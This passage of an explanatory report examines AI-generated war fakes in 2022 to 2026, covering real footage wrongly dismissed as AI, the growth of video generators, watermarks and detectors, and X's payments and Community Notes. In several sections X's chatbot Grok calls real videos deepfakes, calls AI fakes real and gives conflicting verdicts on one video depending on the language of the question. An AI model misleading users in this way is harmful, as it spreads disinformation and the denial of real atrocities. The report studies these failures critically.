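A note that mentions AI is also only one volunteer's opinion. Brookings warns that the figures don't show that anyone used AI, and that some notes probably concern real material that people found inconvenient. Once convincing fakes exist, anyone can dismiss genuine evidence as fake, an effect usually called the "liar's dividend". The volunteers often lack specialist detection tools, which make mistakes anyway.

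### Real footage dismissed as AI

In March 2026, a video of a Netanyahu press conference spread with the claim that he had six fingers on one hand. An X user wrote that "humans usually don't have 6 fingers... AI does" and asked whether he was dead, in a post that drew nearly five million views. Others speculated that an Iranian strike had killed or wounded him and that Israel was using an AI double to hide it.

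The video was real. Forensic researchers explained that the light made part of his palm look like an extra finger, but Chopra writes that the uproar largely drowned them out. Extra fingers had been a good clue that a picture was AI-generated in 2023, as in the one of a baby crawling through rubble in Gaza, but the best image generators had since mostly stopped making that mistake.

A few days later Netanyahu posted a video from a coffee shop and held up both hands. People asked why his cup was still full after a large sip, and shared the result of a detection tool that wrongly rated the clip as almost certainly AI-generated. He then appeared in a third video, with Mike Huckabee, the US ambassador, and people compared his ears with older photos. X's chatbot Grok added to the confusion by calling videos of him deepfakes, according to Brookings. By the end of the month, the claim that he was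 dead and that Israel's videos of him were AI-generated was among the four most widely circulated false stories in the EU. EDMO called it "reverse disinformation".

In 2022 one short video from Zelensky was enough to answer the deepfake of his surrender, while the rumours about Netanyahu continued after he made three. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Zelensky deepfake was clumsy and his government had warned people to expect it. But a new video is unlikely to convince someone who thinks any video of a leader could be AI-generated.

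In the Gaza war, people dismissed real footage from the beginning, usually without mentioning AI. According to EDMO, the claim that "crisis actors" were playing Palestinian victims was among the five most widely circulated false stories in the EU in October 2023. Supporters of the claim used the word "Pallywood", a blend of Palestine and Hollywood. An early exception was an influencer's claim that the photo of a charred body shared by Netanyahu was AI-generated.

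In July 2025, during the famine in Gaza, claims that real pictures of Palestinian victims were false were again among the most widely circulated stories. The usual claim was now that photos of starving children came from another country or year. EDMO reported that Grok had helped to spread it when users asked the chatbot to check the photos.

*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes a case in which a real person was accused specifically of being AI-generated. Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old displaced from northern Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family. Users of the social network Bluesky decided that he was an AI creation because the English text embroidered on his blanket was garbled, though cheap blankets often have nonsense English on them. He spent hours trying to convince strangers that he was real.

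In the 2026 war, too, people dismissed real evidence as fake. After the strike on the school in Minab, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves, and some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated. Later checks confirmed that it was authentic. Alimardani and Rigot point out that the Iranian state had long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, and now its opponents were doing the same to evidence from Iran. Grok misidentified real footage of the ruined school as coming from Pakistan or Afghanistan. AI systems also labelled AI-made videos of the war as authentic, according to Manara Magazine (2026).

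So people denied real suffering before the current AI tools existed, and the claims about actors in 2023 show that such denials can spread widely without them. AI has made denial easier. Someone who says that a photo is old should be able to produce the original, and someone who says that it was staged has to explain who the actors are. Someone who says that it was made with AI only has to point to a strange finger or a misspelt word on a blanket. Constance de Saint Laurent, a professor at Maynooth University in Ireland, told AFP that the main problem was less that people believe fakes than that "they see real news and they don't trust it anymore". That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether such distrust was higher in 2026 than in the earlier wars.

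False claims that real videos were AI may also have raised some of the AI counts. A Community Note saying that a Netanyahu video is not AI contains the word "AI", so Brookings would count it together with notes that expose fakes. EDMO discusses the Netanyahu rumour in the same passage as its March figure for AI content, so the 338 articles in that figure may include some that defend the real videos. If a tenth of the 338 did so, the AI share for March would fall from 20% to 18%, below January's share.

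## What changed in the tools that make fakes?

In February 2022 an ordinary person could use AI to change the face or mouth in an existing video, but couldn't make a video of an air strike that never happened. By February 2026 the same person could generate a ten-second video of one, with sound, from a one-sentence description in about two minutes and for less than a dollar. These improvements match the kinds of fakes that appeared in each war quite well, but match the number of fakes less well.

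| War began | What an ordinary user could make | Tools and access |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2022 | Face-swaps and crude lip-sync on existing video | Face-swapping apps |
| 7 October 2023 | Still images that looked like photographs | DALL-E 3, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion XL |
| 13 June 2025 | Eight-second videos with sound | Veo 3 Fast, three clips a day for $19.99 a month |
| 28 February 2026 | Videos of ten seconds or more with sound, and quick edits of real photos | Sora 2 (free at launch), Grok Imagine, Nano Banana 2, Seedance 2.0 (officially only in China) |

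### From face-swaps to video with sound

The deepfake techniques of 2022 started from real footage. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes how researchers in 2016 transferred one person's facial expressions to another person's face in a video. Another team trained a model on many recordings of a single speaker and could then make that speaker's mouth match an audio track. Both techniques suit a fake speech, because the body and the room come from the original video, but neither can create a scene such as a burning skyscraper. The Zelensky surrender video fits those limits, since it shows one man talking.

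By October 2023 people could make a realistic picture from a one-sentence description, but not much usable video. In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI wrote that video generation "started to seem like it was working" with its own first Sora model, in February 2024. The company has an interest in crediting its own model, but the date fits the well-known AI fakes from the first weeks of the Gaza war, which were all still images.

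Google released Veo 3 just before the June 2025 war. On 20 May, *Introducing Google AI Ultra* (Ben-Yair, 2025) announced early access for US subscribers at $249.99 a month. Ten days later the plan was on sale in 73 countries, and subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan there received ten trial videos, according to Google's *We're bringing Veo 3 to more countries* (2025). On 9 June, four days before Israel's first strikes, *Gemini app Pro subscribers now get three 'Veo 3 Fast' videos* (Li, 2025) reported that Pro subscribers could now make three clips a day with a faster version. The Pro plan cost $19.99 a month, or about 22 cents a clip for someone who used the whole allowance, so the price of regular access had fallen by 92% in under three weeks.

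That timing fits GetReal Security's finding that several fakes from the June war came from Veo 3. But Google launched the tool for subscribers in the Middle East and North Africa only on 3 July, after the ceasefire (Google, 2025). Whoever made those fakes was probably outside the region or had got around the restriction.

Eight months later, many more tools were available. OpenAI had released Sora 2 in September 2025 as a free app, at first by invitation in the US and Canada. xAI released Grok Imagine 1.0, which makes ten-second clips, on 2 February 2026. TechSpot (2026) reported xAI's announcement that users had generated 1.245 billion videos in the previous 30 days. The capacity to make fakes clearly did not limit the number found. If people had passed off one in every million of those videos as war footage, there would have been more than 1,200 fakes in a month, far more than the 110 or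 so that The New York Times found in two weeks.

Two days before the war, Google also released a new image generator and editor. *Nano Banana 2* (Raisinghani, 2026) announced it for the Gemini app and for Google Search, where it was available in 141 additional countries and territories.

Seedance 2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance, probably mattered less in the first weeks of the war, although the BBC named it among the popular tools. ByteDance officially released it in China in early February (Team Seedance, 2026, *Seedance 2.0*). It reached paying users of the video editor CapCut in the Middle East, the US and elsewhere only later, while OpenAI was preparing to close Sora, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* in the newsletter The Batch.

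Henry Ajder, a generative AI specialist, told the BBC that these tools had never been "so available, so easy and so cheap to use". Paid video, however, doesn't seem to have become much cheaper between the two wars with Iran, though subscriptions and per-second prices aren't strictly comparable. In June 2025, a subscriber who used the full allowance paid less than 3 cents a second for Veo 3 Fast clips. Grok Imagine later cost 7 cents a second ($4.20 a minute), according to *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, and outside providers charged 24 to 30 cents a second for Seedance 2.0. But by the 2026 war there was a free option, and a user blocked by one company's filters could try another company's tool.

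### How text or a photo becomes a video

Most of these tools use a method called diffusion, or a close relative of it. Developers take a huge number of captioned pictures, add random noise to them and train a model to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step until an image appears. At each step the model makes one prediction with the user's text and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

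prediction used = (1 + w) × prediction with text − w × prediction without text

A larger w produces sharper pictures that follow the text more closely, but if w is too large, the pictures become less realistic overall.

This was slow and expensive at first. Developers then ran the process on a compressed version of the picture, perhaps an eighth as wide and an eighth as high, and expanded only the result. They also trained new models to do in one step what the old model did in two, and repeated this several times, halving the number of steps each time. Shirvani describes a related method that made generation a hundred times faster.

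A video model removes the noise from a whole block of frames at once. Some of its layers compare different points within one frame, while others compare the same point across frames, so a building keeps its shape throughout the clip. One early video model produced 16 frames of 64 by 64 pixels, about two-thirds of a second at 24 frames per second. Eight seconds of Veo 3 video at the same frame rate contains about 2,700 times as many pixels. To animate a photo, developers can give the model a numerical description of the photo instead of the text. A user can then turn a photo of a real skyline into a video of it burning.

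Keeping frames consistent is especially hard in war scenes, because smoke, debris and running people all move at once and pass in front of one another. OpenAI acknowledged that earlier models would distort reality to satisfy a request. For example, the ball might jump into the hoop even when a basketball player missed the shot. A TikTok clip from June 2025 had a similar failure, in which firefighters vanished.

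In other ways, war footage is easier to fake than most video. Eyewitness clips are often short and shaky, and eight seconds is long enough to show a missile falling and exploding. Longer scenes used to require joining separate clips, and the street or the people might not match from one clip to the next. ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) describes a model that makes 15-second videos with several camera shots in one go.

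A silent explosion is suspicious, and people making fake videos used to have to add convincing sound separately. Veo 3 generated sound along with the picture, including "bustling city sounds", according to Google's *Gemini gets more personal, proactive and powerful*. The AI video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv that the BBC tracked in 2026 also included the sound of explosions.

But a fake didn't need the newest tools to go viral. A Flemish fact-checker, whose work EBU Spotlight summarises, judged that a video of a rocket hitting the Burj Khalifa came from "a slightly older AI model", because the smoke and debris looked like a cartoon. The National (2026) called an AI video of an inflatable Iranian tank "fairly obvious", yet posts about such tanks got thousands of shares. The video supported a story that Iran was tricking its enemies into firing expensive missiles at balloons. People may have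 shared it because they liked the story, and may not have cared how realistic it looked.

### The radar that wasn't in Qatar

Satellite pictures are easy to fake with these tools. They are stills, anyone can copy a genuine one from an online map, and most people don't know what bomb damage looks like from space. Symeon Papadopoulos, a researcher at the Greek institute CERTH, told DW that if someone changes a small detail, "most likely nobody will notice".

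In the best-known case, The Tehran Times posted two pictures on X that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian strike "completely destroyed" it. The "before" picture was a real Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain, dated 10 February 2025. The BBC's account mentions only the Bahrain base, but several other fact-checkers report that the post named Qatar.

The identical parked cars and the SynthID mark showed that the "after" picture was an AI-altered copy. The Australian fact-checker Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, also found buildings at the top and bottom that were missing from the "before" picture. DW reported that the post had more than 950,000 views by the end of March. AFP reported in the Taipei Times (2026) that the picture had millions of views as it spread in several languages.

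However, Iran had hit the base in Bahrain. Genuine satellite images showed damage there, including to the white dome shown in the fake. Jeremy Binnie of the defence intelligence company Janes told The National that an AI mock-up of the base, apparently this one, turned out to show "pretty much exactly what happened". Summers noted that the details of the damage differed. Both seem right. The details in the picture were invented and the caption named the wrong country, but anyone who concluded from the debunking that the base was unharmed would also have been wrong.

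Other satellite fakes were cruder. The AI picture of a strike on a painted aircraft contained meaningless coordinates. An image of burning oil fields in Qatar still had the Gemini logo in the corner. Another picture, from an account impersonating the Chinese company MizarVision, showed many smoke plumes at almost exactly the same stage. Someone had probably copied one plume repeatedly, which doesn't require AI. Brady Africk, who analyses public satellite imagery, told AFP that some of the fakes he sees are manual edits.

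The BBC called AI satellite imagery a new feature of this conflict, but it would be safer to say that it became more common. The Taipei Times mentions earlier reports of fake satellite pictures, made or edited with AI, from the war in Ukraine and the fighting between India and Pakistan. Russia faked satellite images of the Malaysian airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014, before these tools existed.

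### Real photos with invented detail

On 2 March, Kuwait reportedly shot down three US warplanes by mistake. A sharp photo of an American pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man then spread, and some news outlets published it. The pilot had only four fingers on each hand, and the photo contained a SynthID mark. These signs suggested that AI was used, but they didn't prove that the scene was invented.

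But a video showed the same scene, and satellite imagery confirmed the location. AFP's fact-checkers also found an earlier, blurry copy of the photo on Telegram, which their tools classified as real (*AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran*, 2026). Someone had apparently used AI to sharpen it. The program has to fill in plausible detail that a blurry photo lacks, and here that included the pilot's face and probably his hands.

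The change can be more serious. After an Iranian attack near Erbil airport in Iraq, people shared a picture of a huge blaze, but the fire and the column of smoke were far smaller in the original. In January, an AI-sharpened frame from a video of federal agents shooting Alex Pretti in Minneapolis led some people to mistake the phone in his hand for a weapon.

All three are AI fakes if the definition includes altered pictures, though the pilot's photo misleads people much less than the Erbil one. Sharpened photos like these were rare in ImageWhisperer's March sample, but fact-checkers may overlook many more because they have less reason to look closely at a photo of something that really happened.

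### Watermarks

A common way to make an invisible watermark is to hide a string of ones and zeros in a picture as a faint pattern. During training, developers crop, compress and brighten the marked pictures so that the program that reads the pattern learns to find it after ordinary editing. A stronger pattern should be more likely to survive editing, but it is also easier to see.

Google introduced SynthID in 2023. During the June 2025 war, only early testers, such as journalists, could use its detector. In November 2025, Google let everyone check images in the Gemini app (*How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). By late February 2026, people had used the feature more than 20 million times. Fact-checkers could therefore confirm some fakes much more easily in the 2026 war. Part of the small rise in the AI share since June 2025 may come from better detection rather than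 a change in what people posted.

SynthID only identifies content from Google's models, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, so it can't identify a video from Sora or Grok. A positive result also doesn't settle whether the event happened, as the pilot's photo shows.

Many people missed or ignored visible marks, which should be simpler to check. Google added one to Veo videos in May 2025, except those that Ultra subscribers made in its film-making tool. Chopra and colleagues reported that in June The Tehran Times posted a video of a supposed missile strike on Tel Aviv with the Veo mark still on it. In March 2026, pictures of supposedly captured US soldiers circulated with the Gemini logo in the corner.

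### Detectors and old clues

Other detectors measure statistical traces in the image itself. One method adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model and compares the result with the original. Real photos tend to change more than AI-generated ones, because the model is better at reproducing images like those it generates.

In one older test that Shirvani reports, a detector trained on one generator's pictures was 93% to 99% accurate on another generator's. War images are harder for detectors because people crop them, compress them and film them off other screens. DW's fact-checkers ran the picture of burning Qatari oil fields through ImageWhisperer's detector, which rated it as likely AI-generated with only 73% confidence, even though the Gemini logo was visible.

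Even a fairly accurate detector can produce many false alarms when most of the material is real. Suppose 100 of 1,000 war videos are AI fakes, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the real ones. It would flag 90 fakes and 45 real videos, so a third of its alarms would be wrong. This is one reason a detector's score for a single Netanyahu video was poor evidence.

The flaws that let people spot fakes by eye disappear quickly. People in early deepfakes often blinked unnaturally, and researchers built a detector based on that. Extra fingers have also mostly disappeared, as Tuquero noted in March 2026, probably because models are larger and their training data has better captions.

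Counting fingers can now mislead people. The photo of the pilot had too few fingers but showed a real event, and the Netanyahu video in which people saw six fingers was genuine. Garbled text still exposes some fakes, such as the painted aircraft, and ByteDance lists text among Seedance 2.0's weaknesses. But Google advertises accurate, legible text in Nano Banana 2. In June 2025, Hany Farid advised people to be wary of eight-second clips. That still works for some Veo videos, but Grok Imagine's clips last ten seconds and Seedance's last up to 15.

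Comparing a picture with the real place or object is more likely to keep working. PolitiFact identified a video of the supposedly sunken USS Abraham Lincoln as fake because the lines on the deck didn't match photographs of the ship.

### Do better tools explain the increase?

The shift from altered speeches in 2022 to still images in 2023 and then to video is consistent with improving tools. If better tools were the main reason for the 2026 wave, the increase should also have appeared outside the war, and it did. The AI share of European fact-checks had already reached its March level in January.

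The explanation is also weaker for the period between the two wars with Iran. More tools appeared and clips got longer, but the AI share of war fact-checks rose only slightly. The AI share of fact-checks on all topics then fell in April and May, although most of the tools were still available. EDMO partly blamed the end of Sora. But Sora worked until 26 April, so its closure can't explain much of April's fall unless many users left after OpenAI announced the closure in March.

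Better tools explain more of the change from October 2023 to June 2025 than of any earlier or later change. Between the Gaza war and the 2025 Iran war, the share of war fact-checks that involved AI rose steeply. By the second war, most of the AI items were videos, which few people could have made in 2023.

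## What changed in how fakes spread and earn money?

X was already paying users for popular posts and had cut many of its moderators when the Gaza war began. AI fakes were still rare in that war, so neither change alone can explain why they later became more common. Payments may have mattered more once AI tools improved, because a clip that earns a few dollars is only worth making if it costs almost nothing.

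### The platforms at the start of each war

When Russia invaded Ukraine, X was still called Twitter. It gave blue check marks only to accounts it had vetted, such as those of politicians and news organisations, and it didn't share advertising revenue with its users. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. Within ten days he had cut 15% of the team that dealt with harmful content, according to the American investigative newsroom ProPublica. More cuts followed, and X ended its contracts with many outside moderators. It also began selling blue checks to anyone for $8 a month and gave buyers priority in searches, replies and feeds. In place of the old safeguards, Musk expanded Community Notes, which Twitter had launched in 2021 under the name Birdwatch.

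X began sharing revenue with creators in July 2023, according to Mercante (2026) in *X creates a new revenue model for creators*. Search Engine Land reported that an account at first needed 15 million impressions (appearances of its posts on someone's screen) within three months to qualify. By August X had lowered the threshold to five million, and a reporter for Fortune (2023) with a self-described "measly" account signed up at once. On 29 October, three weeks into the Gaza war, X stopped paying for posts that a Community Note had corrected. Hetzner (2023), in *Elon Musk threatens to demonetize X creators who spread verifiable falsehoods*, reported that this change followed an EU crackdown on disinformation.

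Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made its biggest change in 2025, when it ended its US fact-checking programme, in which outside organisations rated posts, in favour of user-written notes like X's. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the programme had led to "too much censorship". Meta kept fact-checking in other regions, including the EU, Latin America and parts of Asia, and Chopra reports that AFP still works for it in 26 languages.

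| War began | Who checked posts | Payments on Twitter/X | Duty to disclose AI on Twitter/X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2022 | Twitter's moderators; Meta's outside fact-checkers | No revenue sharing | None |
| 7 October 2023 | Fewer moderators and Community Notes at X; Meta's outside fact-checkers | Subscribers with five million impressions in three months | None |
| 13 June 2025 | Community Notes at X, where users also asked Grok; Meta's outside fact-checkers, except in the US | Same threshold | None |
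| 28 February 2026 | As in June 2025 | Same threshold, larger pool of money | From 3 March, for war videos by paid users |

X announced the larger pool on 17 January 2026, saying it was doubling the money it shared, according to The Mainstream's *X rolls out expanded monetization push and major rewards for creators* (2026). X attributed the increase to growth in subscriptions. Each view didn't necessarily earn twice as much, since more subscribers also means more views that count towards payment.

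### What the falling Burj Khalifa could earn

To earn money from a fake on X in March 2026, someone had to buy a Premium subscription and attract at least 500 verified followers. The account's posts also needed five million views in three months, without paid promotion. X's *Creator Revenue Sharing* sets out these terms, along with an identity check by the payment company Stripe. X paid every two weeks if it owed the account at least $30. The amount depended partly on views by verified users in the Home timeline, and a view by someone with a more expensive subscription could be worth more.

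X doesn't publish its pay rate, but Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher in Queensland, estimated for the BBC that it could be about 8 to 12 dollars per million verified impressions.

One AI clip shows Dubai's Burj Khalifa collapsing in a cloud of dust. (It is a different fake from the video of the tower in flames.) By the time a Community Note appeared under it, it had more than 12 million views on X. At Graham's rates, the most it could have earned from those views is roughly:

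12 million views × $8 per million = $96

12 million views × $12 per million = $144

The true figure was probably much lower, because the sum counts every viewer as a verified user. Fewer than 1% of X's users subscribe to Premium, according to Social Media Today. Subscribers presumably spend more time on X, so their share of views is probably higher. But if they accounted for a tenth of the 12 million views, the clip would have earned only $10 to $14, which is below the minimum payout. And because the clip eventually got a note, it should have earned nothing if X applied its 2023 rule. It isn't known whether the account was in the programme.

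On Graham's figures, five million impressions would earn at most $40 to $60, though he called viral AI content "basically a money printer" for accounts that have qualified. Three months of Premium cost $24 at the 2023 price, so the business makes sense only for someone who can produce fakes in bulk at almost no cost. By 2026 that was possible, since a clip cost less than a dollar and some tools were free. One viral clip could then earn enough to cover a hundred failures. If X counts posts that later receive a note, 12 million views in a day would also take a new account past the five-million threshold to qualify for payouts.

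People can also earn more by running many accounts. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, wrote that his team had found a man in Pakistan managing 31 accounts that posted AI war videos, NDTV reported. All of them were hacked, and on 27 February, the day before the war began, they had been given names like "Iran War Monitor". If each had only just reached five million impressions, the man could have earned at most $1,240 to $1,860 from them in three months, which would buy much more in Pakistan than in California.

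Similar businesses exist on other platforms. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) describes a man in Pakistan who earns money through Meta's advertising scheme from racist videos aimed at British viewers. An AI video of British prime minister Keir Starmer got around 400,000 views on Facebook and Instagram in the week after the war began. On YouTube, a network of channels mixed real war news with invented events and used AI presenters without disclosing that they were AI. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) lists the war in Ukraine and tensions between Armenia and Azerbaijan among their subjects, so the method was not specific to Iran.

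### "In 99 per cent of cases"

Someone asked Bier whether anybody was paying the 31 accounts to spread propaganda. He answered that they were "just broke people" chasing revenue sharing, and that "in 99 per cent of cases, it's just people looking to game monetisation".

X has published no data to support this, and the 99% sounds more like a figure of speech than a measurement. X doesn't disclose how many accounts are in the programme, and it didn't answer the BBC's questions about it. Bier was in a good position to know, because X can see who receives its payments and who runs several accounts from one place. But X had a reason to prefer this explanation, since small-time fraud is less embarrassing than a foreign influence campaign.

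Other evidence casts doubt on such a high figure. Researchers told AFP that a vast number of the users posting AI content aren't in the revenue-sharing programme. Some of them may hope to qualify, but others presumably support one side or enjoy the attention. ISD studied the accounts in the two networks with a billion views in detail, but couldn't establish whether the networks were after money or had political aims. Money was probably a common motive, though how common is unknown, and the maker of the anti-Muslim videos shows that it can be enough without any belief in the message.

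### X's rule of 3 March

On the fourth day of the war, Bier announced that X would stop paying users for 90 days if they posted AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without disclosing the use of AI. A further violation makes the suspension permanent. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) calls this X's first rule requiring any AI disclosure. The penalty is much harsher than under the 2023 rule, which took away a corrected post's revenue but let the account keep earning from everything else.

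The posts stay up, as 404 Media (2026) pointed out. The rule also covers only a small part of the problem. The Times of Israel's *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant* noted that Bier hadn't mentioned AI photos and that most users earn nothing from X, so they have no payments to lose. The rule also doesn't cover video-game clips or old footage with false captions. Neither the AI satellite picture of the American base in Bahrain nor the clip of the Tianjin explosion, for example, would have broken it.

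X finds violations through Community Notes or metadata, the hidden information that many AI tools attach to their files. According to BOOM, Bier said X had found metadata from OpenAI's Sora in several fake war videos. But metadata is easy to remove. In October 2025, the publication Indicator tested AI labels and found that generators added metadata unevenly and platforms often failed to detect it.

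Notes were scarce too. Indicator searched the notes available around the time of the announcement and found only 11 posts with a published note that flagged an AI fake of the war. The AI video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv appeared in more than 300 posts across several platforms. The 11 posts had more than 36 million views, an average of over three million each, so some of the most viewed fakes did get notes. But a few of the 11 showed still images of Ali Khamenei's corpse, which the rule on videos doesn't cover.

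Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech called the policy "a reasonable countermeasure" but doubted that X could enforce it with both high precision (rarely punishing anyone for a real video) and high recall (catching most of the fakes). Suspending more accounts on weaker evidence raises recall but usually lowers precision.

About two weeks later, AFP's fact-checkers were still finding a stream of AI fakes, many from accounts with blue checks. The fakes included scenes of a tearful American soldier in a bombed-out embassy and a destroyed US fleet. Joe Bodnar of ISD noted that an AI clip of a "nuclear-capable" Iranian strike on Israel had received more views than Bier's announcement. Bier had personally asked one Premium account to label its AI video of the Burj Khalifa in flames. The account ignored him, and the post stayed online and passed two million views.

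These are only examples, and they don't show how many fakes there would have been without the rule. X didn't tell AFP how many accounts it had suspended from payments. In April ISD described enforcement as inconsistent, though by then X had removed many of the accounts in the two networks.

In the same month as the rule, X proposed a broader change that would have stopped rewarding users for posts about politics outside their own country, such as people in Pakistan who posted about Iran. Musk dropped the plan after some of his favourite users complained, according to Social Media Today. In April X reduced payments to accounts that mainly collect other people's posts. TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* argues that X was penalising behaviour its own programme had helped to reward.

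In September X closed the programme. Allegra Jacchia, who runs X's work with creators, said the incentives had become "misaligned" (Pavithran, *New rules revealed*, 2026). Under X's *Original Content Rewards Program* (2026), a post earns nothing if it contains disinformation, has a helpful Community Note, or is copied or re-uploaded. The rule on AI war videos still applies. The new terms hurt people who post recycled footage, but someone who generates a new fake can at least claim to have made it. X also excludes posts "created or posted using automated means", though Social Media Today noted that X hadn't said whether this covers AI images and videos. If it doesn't, the new terms could push some people from old clips towards AI fakes.

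X has since done more to encourage video. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X launches new bonus program for video creators* that around the start of November X began offering invited users cash for posting videos. There don't seem to be any published figures on how the programme has affected war fakes.

### Twenty hours without a note

The clip of the collapsing Burj Khalifa had been on X for 20 hours when the analyst Tal Hagin wrote that it had "10 million views and no Community Note". The note appeared a few hours later, when the clip had just over 12 million views. So at least about four-fifths of the audience had watched it without a correction.

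These delays result from the system's design. A volunteer must notice the post and write a note, and then enough raters with differing views must approve it. This prevents one political side from attaching notes to everything it dislikes, but it takes a lot of work. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, found that each successful note by a human required 908 ratings on average. Notes typically waited about six hours for a decision.

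Other measurements of the delay vary. ProPublica and Columbia University's Tow Center studied 2,000 posts containing debunked claims, all by verified accounts and from the first month of the Gaza war. Notes typically took seven hours early in that month and just over five by November. A later study by ISD found a median of more than 15 hours. It also found that only 10% of a sample of popular posts with false claims about two hurricanes in 2024 ever got a note, after an average of 46 hours. These studies cover different topics and kinds of post, so they don't show that notes became slower. But there is no sign that notes had become much faster by 2026, and most people see a post in its first few hours.

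More than 90% of Community Notes on X were never published, according to a 2025 study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas cited by AFP. Political disagreement can block even simple corrections. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes a false claim about a vote count that dozens of volunteers tried to correct, but none of their notes won enough agreement to be published.

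Volunteers seem less likely to have disagreed about the Burj Khalifa fake, since anyone in central Dubai could see that the tower was still standing. Perhaps too few of them saw the early notes, or some thought a note was unnecessary because the fake was obvious. In 2023, Keith Coleman, who leads Community Notes, similarly told ProPublica that people could take some AI images for artistic depictions.

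Notes on X are also missing from many copies of a fake. In October 2023 X announced that it would attach a note about an image or video to every post containing it. ProPublica tested this with the AI picture of a father and five children in the rubble of Gaza. Notes on the image had appeared thousands of times, but only seven of 22 posts by verified accounts had one.

### Asking Grok

Many people asked X's chatbot, Grok, instead of waiting for a note. Users have been able to tag Grok in a reply since March 2025, according to Michigan Public (2025), so this wasn't an option when the wars in Ukraine and Gaza began.

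DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined more than 100,000 posts in which users questioned Grok during the first three days of the June 2025 war. An AI-generated video of a destroyed airport had more than 6.8 million views. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that Grok sometimes denied and confirmed the damage within the same minute, and that it placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. DFRLab found that Grok's answers were more consistent when it referred to Community Notes. If the notes caused this, a late note also means less consistent answers when most people are asking.

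The errors continued in 2026, in both directions. In many cases seen by the BBC, Grok described the AI video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv as real. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War* describes a silent AI video of missiles raining down. When users asked about it in English, Grok identified it as footage of real Iranian strikes and gave a date. When they asked in Arabic, it placed the video in Gaza.

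BOOM found that Grok also gave three conflicting accounts of one real video from the bombed school in Minab. When users asked about photos of the graves there, Grok said they were from Jakarta.

Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Factnameh that Grok guesses what a picture shows, partly from the wording of the question, rather than examining the picture as an investigator would. This could explain why the language matters. A question like "Is this real?" invites a guess, so he recommends asking only about what is visible, such as text, flags or licence plates.

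Nobody seems to have measured how often Grok was right. Fact-checkers collect its mistakes, and its correct answers rarely make the news. Still, if Grok gives different verdicts on the same video in two languages, its verdicts are not much use as evidence.

### What Meta and TikTok did

The BBC asked Meta and TikTok whether they would also stop paying for unlabelled AI war videos. Neither replied.

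Meta's handling of an AI fake from the June 2025 war is unusually well documented because a user appealed to its Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions. On 15 June, a Facebook page that presented itself as a news source posted the fake, a video of ruined buildings in Haifa with the words "Live now". The video had more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but neither Meta nor its fact-checking partners reviewed it, even though AFP had already debunked a very similar video from TikTok.

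After the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta decided the video didn't break its rules. Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) explains that the company removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or that interferes with political processes. Meta also saw no need for an AI label. The board agreed that Meta could leave the video up but ruled that the video should have carried a "High Risk AI" label, according to the Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*. When the board asked about the people behind the page, Meta disabled three accounts for abuse and removed the page. The page had been eligible for Stars, a programme through which viewers pay creators.

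The board thought Meta may have applied fact-checkers' ratings too narrowly, so that AFP's verdict on one copy of the video didn't carry over to a near-copy. The failure can't simply be blamed on Meta's decision to end its fact-checking programme in the United States, because the user who posted the video was in the Philippines, where the programme was still running.

The board also criticised Meta for relying on users to declare that their videos are AI-made, and called for better detection and a separate set of rules on AI content. Its criticism of the labels fits Indicator's audit, in which Instagram labelled only 15 of the 105 AI images uploaded.

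TikTok had deleted accounts behind the fakes of weeping Ukrainian soldiers, but it doesn't seem to have announced a special policy for the 2026 war. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), which covers several platforms and is not limited to the war, found that AI content accounted for 24% of the misinformation identified on TikTok.

### What already paid in October 2023

ProPublica and the Tow Center studied 2,000 posts on X from the first month of the Gaza war, all by accounts with blue checks. The posts had half a billion views in total. One account, called "ISRAEL MOSSAD", got nearly six million views by presenting a video-game clip as Israel's new air defence system. Forty large accounts that had each posted debunked material at least three times gained almost five million followers that month, and only seven of them appeared to have faced any action from X.

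False war footage could already bring a huge audience, and possibly some money, in October 2023. But only about 7% of the posts without a note, or roughly 110 of 1,600, used AI images. The rest used old clips, video game footage and false captions, which were free.

One likely reason people chasing views would switch to AI, even though old clips are free, is that a newly generated video has no original for fact-checkers to find and no earlier note for X to attach. AI can also show events that no old footage does, such as the Burj Khalifa collapsing. These advantages depend on the tools, and the payments would have rewarded them in 2023 too if good AI video had existed.

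Grok began replying to users and Meta ended its US programme after the Gaza war started, but both changes were in place by June 2025. The main change in incentives between the two wars with Iran was that X doubled its payment pool in January 2026. This may have encouraged more people to post fakes of every kind, but the AI share of war fact-checks rose only slightly.

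## Did governments and a shortage of real footage add to the flood?

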